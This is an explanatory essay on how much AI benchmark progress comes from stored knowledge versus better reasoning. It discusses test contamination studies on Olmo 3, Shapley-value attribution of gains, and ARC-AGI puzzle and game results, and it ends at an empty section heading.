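# How much of AI progress is stored knowledge and how much is better reasoning

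## Why a test score mixes knowledge and reasoning

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model consists mostly of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which store everything it has learned. Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Those scores have risen for years. A newer model may score higher because it has more facts stored in its weights or because it reasons better with the facts it has.

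The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are trained in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and uses the most data, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model. Post-training then refines the base model with further examples and with rewards for good output. In one type of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on an answer that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding.

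Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same review illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Both systems had presumably stored the fact that people grind coffee beans, but only the reasoning system used it.

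Olmo 3, a family of models, is a useful case because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Building the larger base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. The paper also compares a later version of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with its predecessor of the same size, OLMo 2. The score rose from 4.6 to 80.6 on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 36.4 to 57.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell from 37.2 to 30.9 on PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts.

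The first two results are fairly easy to interpret. The large gain in competition mathematics did not come from knowing more trivia. The 21-point gain on GPQA is harder to interpret. The new model was trained in step-by-step reasoning and the old one was not, but the new model's developers also added a large collection of scientific papers to the training data, and those may contain facts needed to answer GPQA questions. Either change, or both, could explain the gain.

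*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) starts from the observation that models learn content and the ability to manipulate it at the same time, during pretraining, and that the two become entangled. We therefore can't credit all the knowledge to pretraining and all the reasoning to post-training.

### Where the line runs

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieving knowledge from reasoning by how much a model must transform information to reach an answer. Retrieving knowledge means recalling relevant information with little or no change. Reasoning means deriving an answer by combining or transforming information through intermediate operations (inference, calculation, comparison, or keeping track of a changing state). The paper treats the distinction as a continuum, since most tasks need some of each.

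Some test questions depend mainly on stored knowledge and others mainly on reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the name and height of the world's tallest mountain and another about the value of (7 − 4) × 7. Nobody can deduce the height of Everest from general principles, but a model can still work out the arithmetic problem if it wasn't in the training data.

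Even these examples mix knowledge and reasoning. The arithmetic needs the convention that brackets come first, and most people recall 3 × 7 = 21 without working it out. Questions of pure fact can also involve reasoning, an effect that Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact from Wikipedia as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They then asked about the same fact in ordinary questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). The leading models they tested had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate thoughts. With thinking switched on, the models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had missed. A model's score on a trivia test can therefore rise even if it has stored no new facts.

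Most benchmark questions require both knowledge and reasoning. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives a typical example: 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin occupy 49.2 litres, so what is the pressure in atmospheres? A model has to recall the gas law, PV = nRT, and the value of the constant R, 0.0821. Then it has to rearrange the formula and calculate the answer, 1.0. A model that has forgotten the law and a model that gets the algebra wrong both score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

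Whole benchmarks also mix knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues class GPQA as mainly a reasoning test but note that it requires substantial knowledge of science. They class SciQ, a collection of school-level science questions, as mainly a knowledge test, though they note that some items need a small inference. Because a single accuracy figure does not separate knowledge from reasoning, they look for the difference in activity inside the models.

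### Stored methods

Much of what a model has stored is procedural knowledge, meaning methods such as how to do long division, flatten a list in a computer program, or find the slope of a line. This kind of knowledge makes the border between knowledge and reasoning disputable. Someone who divides 7,482 by 29 works through intermediate steps and reaches an answer they have never seen before, which counts as reasoning by the test of transformation. But they are also following by rote a method they learned at school.

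Ruis and colleagues found evidence that models draw on their training data differently for factual and mathematical questions. They estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to 40 questions of each kind. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to do that type of problem, in formulas or code, and a document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others.

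Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason in a way unlike retrieval. That seems right about the answers, but whether it is right about the methods depends on what counts as retrieval, which researchers define differently. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, groups reasoning with parsing and instruction-following as "procedural capability", and contrasts these with facts that a model can only have memorized. Li therefore excludes questions that sound factual but whose answers follow from a rule, such as those about the systematic names of chemical elements. Anyone who knows the naming scheme can work out "ununennium" for element 119 without having seen the word.

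*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It reserves "reasoning" for a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. The paper gives the example of one model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may need real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may use something closer to muscle memory, even if the problem is identical. On this view, what a question tests depends on the model's history, so no one can tell just by reading the question.

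Whether methods count as knowledge or as reasoning matters in practice, because they seem to affect performance a lot. In a pilot study for *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), researchers gave models short passages of either relevant facts or relevant methods along with each problem. Both helped, and the methods generally helped more. Some of what looks like weak reasoning may therefore be a model not knowing the right method. Counting methods as knowledge would shrink the share of progress attributed to reasoning, perhaps by a great deal, so it is safer to treat procedural knowledge as a separate category.

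Psychologists draw a similar distinction for people, but in a slightly different place. In 1943, Raymond Cattell proposed separating fluid ability, which shows in novel problems that depend little on prior learning, from crystallized ability, which shows in things like vocabulary (*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, 2025). Crystallized ability includes practised skill, so long division counts as crystallized even though it takes many steps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the distinction to AI. Its example is a small network that learned a general algorithm for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The algorithm works on sums outside the training examples, but the paper still counts it as crystallized because the network learned it during training and does not adapt it afterwards.

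Fluid and crystallized ability are also easier to tell apart in people than in AI models, because fluid ability declines over adult life while crystallized ability grows. Successive AI models usually differ in size, data and post-training all at once, and both abilities tend to improve together.

### Dividing up a gain

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions and could measure both abilities exactly, it would still be hard to say how much of a gain each one produced, as a small calculation shows.

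On a test made of questions like the gas problem, a model answers a question correctly only if it knows the fact, which has probability k, and makes the inference, which has probability r. If the two are independent, the expected score is k × r. The old model has k = 0.5 and r = 0.4, so it scores 0.20. The new one has k = 0.8 and r = 0.9, so it scores 0.72. How much of the 0.52 gain is due to knowledge?

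We can split the gain by upgrading one ability at a time, but the split depends on which ability we upgrade first. If we start with knowledge, the new model's knowledge and the old model's reasoning give a score of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so knowledge adds 0.12 and reasoning adds the remaining 0.40. If we start with reasoning, the score rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so reasoning adds 0.25 and knowledge adds the remaining 0.27.

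| Order of crediting | Gain credited to knowledge | Gain credited to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning first | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 0.195 | 0.325 |

Both orders account for the whole gain, but knowledge gets 23% of the credit in one and 52% in the other, so the same two models could support opposite conclusions about which ability contributed more. The difference comes from 0.15 of the score (0.3 × 0.5), which represents questions that the new model gets right only because both abilities improved. Each order credits all of that 0.15 to the ability that comes last.

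Averaging over the orders splits that 0.15 in half. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and it is widely used when causes interact. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for explaining why two bank forecasts differ, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) applies it to climate simulations. The work grows quickly with the number of causes. Adding procedural knowledge as a third factor would require averaging over six orders and scoring eight combinations of old and new abilities, most of which don't match any existing model.

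The average treats the two abilities alike, which is a good reason to use it, but it is still a convention. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) compares it with a method that uses logarithms, which would give knowledge 0.191 here. That is very close to the average, but only because of these particular numbers. If the old model could not make the inference at all (r = 0), the logarithm would be undefined without a special patch, and crediting knowledge first would give it a share of zero, however many facts the new model had added.

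The trouble arises because knowledge and reasoning multiply. Psychometricians, who study test design, call this a noncompensatory model. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that success in such a model is likely only when every skill is high. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, because the contributions are added before a curve converts the total into a probability. Each skill's contribution to that total is the same whichever skill is credited first. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) sets out both models for planning by language models, so which one suits a given test is an empirical question. Multiplication seems to describe the gas problem much better, because skill at algebra can't make up for not knowing the gas law.

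Researchers have met this difficulty before when measuring AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used Shapley values to divide the gains since 2014 between more computing power and better algorithms, and found weak evidence that computing power contributed more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends strongly on the reference point. A claim that "60% of progress is reasoning" should therefore specify its reference point and the order in which it credits knowledge and reasoning.

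The product k × r is also only an approximation of a real test score. Models can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, and the results of Calderon and colleagues imply that k and r are not independent, because a model that thinks for longer also recalls more.

### Evidence that could separate them

Experiments can still measure the two factors, though they can't settle which convention to use. The simplest way is to hold one factor constant. If the test supplies the gas law, k rises to nearly 1 and the score becomes an estimate of r. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) similarly keeps the knowledge constant and changes the model. *SynthWorlds* (2025) compares scores on two collections of documents with the same structure, one about real things and one about invented things, for which outside knowledge is useless. It takes the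 difference in scores as the benefit of stored facts. Questions like Li's, whose answers no one can derive, come close to measuring k alone.

Another option is to use matched questions. Abdaljalil and colleagues paired the gas problem with one about the acidity of a solution, which has the same steps (recall a formula, substitute, compute) but a different formula. They then compared reasoning versions of models with standard ones. In 63 of the 69 cases (91%) where the reasoning version improved on at least one question, it improved on only one of the pair, and they attribute those gains to knowledge. But some of these gains may reflect better reasoning, as they acknowledge. If the standard version had already solved one question, only the other left room for improvement, and a model that lacks the acid formula will fail that question however well it reasons. They therefore treat 91% as an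 upper bound on the share of gains due to knowledge.

Researchers can also look for evidence outside the test. They can search the training data for the questions and their close equivalents, alter a model's weights to see which abilities get worse, or give the model problems that nobody has solved. The answers to those problems cannot have been in the training data, although the methods for reaching them may have been.

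## Searching the training data for the test questions

Test questions often end up in the text that models learn from, a problem researchers call contamination. People post the questions online, discuss the answers and write similar exercises, and developers collect much of that text for training. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, so a test meant to measure reasoning partly measures stored knowledge.

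Developers usually filter out training documents that share long runs of words with a test question. These filters catch copies but can miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. They searched for such duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data, then trained models on duplicates to measure how much test scores rose.

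### The search

The study used four benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces contains harder problems from programming competitions. MuSR contains long stories, of which the study used murder mysteries with two suspects. ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house.

The researchers started with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings got similar vectors. They converted each test question the same way and ranked the passages by their cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

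Two stories about sharing cakes can be very similar but need quite different algorithms, so the researchers didn't rely on similarity alone to identify duplicates. For each programming problem, they took the most similar 0.1% of passages and picked 100 from each of five training datasets, either the closest 100 or a random sample. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each passage posed the same task as the test problem or a larger task that included it. A stronger Gemini model re-checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

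They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as the same task, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs.

The search found at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms inflate the figures. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of non-duplicates will flag at least one of 100 unrelated passages more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). The second check should remove many of these errors, but the figures for the single closest match are probably more reliable. That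 match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP exercises and 28% of CodeForces problems.

Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The researchers reproduced the methods that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and added some common alternatives. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed pairs. Together, the methods removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Nearly all such filters compare strings of text (GPT-3's looked for 13 matching words in a row), so they miss most duplicates that share only the algorithm.

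### What counts as a duplicate

The most common kind of duplicate is a different problem that the same algorithm solves, which accounts for 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second, and a standard method called Kadane's algorithm solves both.

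Calling this contamination seems a bit harsh. Programming courses teach Kadane's algorithm, and a student who used it in an exam wouldn't be cheating. The student would also need some reasoning to notice that the 0s and 1s can be turned into a sum. Many of these duplicates therefore supply procedural knowledge. Every MBPP exercise has a duplicate partly because Olmo 3's training data covers introductory programming, as it should.

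Some of the matched items would even teach an incorrect solution, because the first judge compared only the tasks. It paired an exercise on the volume of a sphere with a C function that uses the formula (4/3) × π × r³. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns three-quarters of the right volume.

The researchers found nothing resembling the puzzle benchmark MuSR in the data they searched. For ZebraLogic, another puzzle benchmark, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

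This accident lets us roughly estimate how much the copies raised the model's score. Olmo 3's developers reported that its ZebraLogic score rose during post-training from 18% after training on example answers to 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and then to 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the preference data, so they credit the first 10.4 points to better general reasoning. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from training on the test. If so, contamination explains at most 30% of the rise from 18% to 32.9%, even though half the test was in the training data.

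### Training on duplicates

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so the researchers measured their effect. They split each of three benchmarks in half and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 further on one half (the "seen" half). Some runs used exact copies of the questions in that half, and others used semantic duplicates written by language models. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied step-by-step answers for the model to imitate. The researchers then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related area.

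If training raises scores on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization, meaning the model has learned something that extends only to new questions of the same kind. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark (score before) | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
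| MuSR (66.0) | Semantic duplicates, most altered version | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

MuSR fits the idea of shallow generalization best. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves and stayed flat on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so those puzzles may be too hard for it to show improvement.

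Duplication may also have had little to do with the MuSR gain, since the model did no better on mysteries it had seen than on those it hadn't. MuSR generates all its mysteries in the same way, from trees of facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and the model may have learned a procedure for weighing such facts. Its teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 91.6% on these mysteries. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, the trained model reached only about 82%.

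Spiesberger and colleagues checked whether similar material that wasn't duplicated would work as well by training the model on the passages from Olmo 3's data that were closest to MuSR. Its accuracy barely changed, but those passages weren't murder mysteries of this type. A better comparison would use fresh mysteries from the same generator, which would probably help about as much as the duplicates did.

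The ZebraLogic results fit the idea poorly. Semantic duplicates hardly helped, and a version that combined three kinds of alteration lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles differed too much in style from the test. The model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

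On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half, mostly through memorization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar result for much smaller models, with up to 344 million parameters. The researchers mixed copies of MATH, a mathematics test, into web text for pretraining and found that the higher scores came from memorization, not generalization.

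Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP had a broader effect, raising accuracy by 7 to 9 points on MBPP and by almost 12 on the control, HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. By the study's definition this isn't shallow generalization, since the model seems to have become better at Python exercises in general. This complicates the argument considerably, because MBPP is the benchmark with duplicates throughout Olmo 3's data, and the benchmark with the clearest shallow pattern had no natural duplicates.

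### A realistic dose

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than these experiments used. About 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a given MBPP exercise were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 passages (0.4 × 0.001). To apply that rate to MuSR, the researchers trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, then repeated the training after replacing 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries.

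After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on unseen mysteries. The scores were 62.4% against 51.0% for Olmo 3, 68.9% against 59.0% for Qwen3, and 74.7% against 63.3% for Qwen3.5. An earlier draft, summarized on the web page *soft contamination*, reported a gain of 13 to 19 points.

The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, the contaminated version had no advantage on unseen mysteries, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Each seen mystery also had four duplicates, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. That share is realistic only in a limited sense, because murder mysteries in MuSR's format are not among the most common tasks on the internet, as beginners' Python exercises probably are.

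### From Olmo 3 to the leading models

The models in these experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the leading developers don't publish the training data for their larger models. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that this data contains more duplicates, because there is more of it and because developers now deliberately produce rephrased text. That seems plausible, but the effect on scores could still be smaller, because a model that can already solve a problem gains little from having seen it. The researchers conclude that benchmark gains are real but partly shallow, and they warn that readers could mistake their work for a "debunking" of AI and become complacent.

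Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can write a new version of the test and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

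Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, especially in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that stronger models had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen the test. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

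Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used an easier method than searching the training data. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. All else being equal, a model that reasons should do as well on the variants as on the originals. The 25 models they tested generally did worse, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

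*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) weakens that conclusion. It re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and only 8 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in about half of those 8. When the models wrote a program to do the arithmetic, large numbers no longer made a significant difference. The researchers found only two models whose results had no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. All 20 models were old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so this is better evidence about the original claim than about current AI.

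Newer models do better on reworded problems. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded 130 harder high-school problems while keeping the numbers and answers the same. Two models with about 1.5 billion parameters lost 10 and 12 points. GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference equivalent to one problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't drop. Two Claude models each lost about 3 points.

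In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on in seven ways. The stronger models among the four tested handled paraphrases, typing errors and format changes well. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, or when a problem rested on an impossible premise and the model should have objected. Memorizing GSM8K wouldn't explain these weaknesses.

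In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found 13.8% of them online together with the answer. To estimate how much contamination raises scores, they multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, which gave about 4 points (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04). They didn't measure this gain, and the formula would yield one even for a model that had never seen the test.

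Their other experiments have problems too. When GPT-4o reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' average accuracy fell by 7.0 points. Averaged by subject, the fall is 11.5 points, but the two figures should roughly agree because the subjects were nearly equal in size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and never filled in a missing word correctly. A fault in how the researchers read the model's answers seems much more likely to explain this than the special kind of memorization they propose.

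They also report that 72.5% of questions triggered signs of memorization. Most of those signs come from asking models to fill in a missing word, which a good reader can often do from context. Asking for the exact wording of a hidden wrong answer is a better test, and the models reproduced it 14% of the time on average. Some wrong answers can also be guessed, but this result probably reflects some exposure to MMLU.

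### Progress as wider coverage

Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that reasoning scores have risen partly because growing training data contains more near-copies of test questions. A broader version of this view is that AI progress consists largely of adding more tasks to the training data. Models would then seem better at new problems mainly because their training had already covered more of them.

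The evidence so far doesn't establish this. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data of only one model, so they can't tell whether duplicates have become more common from one generation to the next. A direct test would search the data of successive models and check whether scores rose most on the questions that had gained duplicates. The test would also need to account for difficulty, because easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have duplicates and a model would do better on them anyway.

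Even if the view is right, wider coverage may be very useful. Much of what people want from AI resembles something that others have done before, and a programmer who needs to flatten a nested list doesn't care whether the model reasoned its way to the code. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers who follow this strategy should say openly that they no longer keep training and test problems apart. They add that filling in between known examples, even perfectly, may not be the same as handling problems unlike any of them.

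The difference matters most for tasks with few examples to learn from, such as using a company's private software or working in a new field of research. If progress comes from coverage, a high score on familiar problems is a poor predictor of performance on these tasks, and developers can improve that performance only by finding or making suitable training data.

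## Puzzles whose rules the model has not seen

Searching a model's training data can reveal that a question appeared there, but it can't easily rule out that similar ones did. Another approach is to design a test in which outside knowledge is of little use. Such a test gives the player the rules, or lets the player discover them, and checks whether the player can use them. The best-known examples are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks (short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs all three.

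Chollet set out the argument behind these puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. For example, a program can play Go better than any human and be useless at everything else. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, how much practice it had, and how far the new task lies from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. On this definition, a model does not become more intelligent if it improves only because its training covered more tasks.

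Every test requires some knowledge, so the ARC benchmarks are designed to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has. For example, the player needs to know that objects hold together when they move and that a closed shape has an inside and an outside.

### A grid puzzle and a game

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In a simple puzzle, every input has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops while others have gaps. In the outputs, the cells inside the closed loops are yellow. Most people would see this at a glance. A language model receives the grids as numbers, one for each colour. If black is 0, green is 3 and yellow is 4, it has to infer that the row 0 3 0 0 3 sometimes becomes 0 3 4 4 3 and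 sometimes stays the same, depending on whether the loop closes elsewhere in the grid.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format, but its puzzles combine several rules. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to find out by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

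One of the games, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played it in a setup that let it run its own code. Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. In another game, s5i5, the player operates coloured mechanisms that extend, shorten and rotate. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on this game, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the position of a rotation control.

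The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human result. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, using as many actions as the human, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores a quarter of that, or 10%. A fourfold rise in the score can therefore come from finishing the same levels in half the actions.

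ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it means people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. The forum post *momom2's shortform* estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%, and complains that the scoring exaggerates the gap between humans and AI. The scoring does magnify the gap, because it squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. But ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so even the slowest permitted finish earns (1/5)² = 4%. A model that scores below 1% has therefore failed to finish most of the levels, weighted by difficulty.

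### From 3% to 100%

No system did well on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. Language models became far larger in the following years and stored far more knowledge, but models without a chain of thought still did poorly on the benchmark as of March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, from late 2024, were the first language models to do well on it.

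o3 scored only 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). The table shows later results on puzzles and games that ARC Prize keeps hidden from the public.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
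| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) gives the November figures for the standard setup in *ARC Prize 2026*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier given 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapted scores, so the 97.7% is presumably an adapted score too.

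The two setups differ in what a model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model wrote about a sixth as much text, and its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI put the average human tester at 48% on the same games.

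Changing the setup doesn't alter a model's weights, so GPT-6 Astra had the same stored knowledge when it scored 62.7% as when it scored 99.9%. It could also presumably reason equally well at any given moment. The extra 37 points came from letting it build on its earlier reasoning. The adapted score therefore seems a better guide to how well a model can reason about an unfamiliar game, while the standard score is better for comparing companies on equal terms. Within the standard setup, scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months, which is a very large gain. This is a fairer measure of how much models improved than the rise from 0.5% in March to 100% in November, which is partly due to the change in setup.

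These results are expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 per game, and its best standard run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. The grid puzzles are much cheaper. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and the small specialised system that won the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

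However, Astra was more efficient than people when measured in actions. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than humans even after it learned to finish the games. Action counts are closer than dollar cost to what Chollet meant by efficiency, but they cover only practice inside the game, while his definition also counts the practice a system had beforehand.

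### New games of a familiar kind

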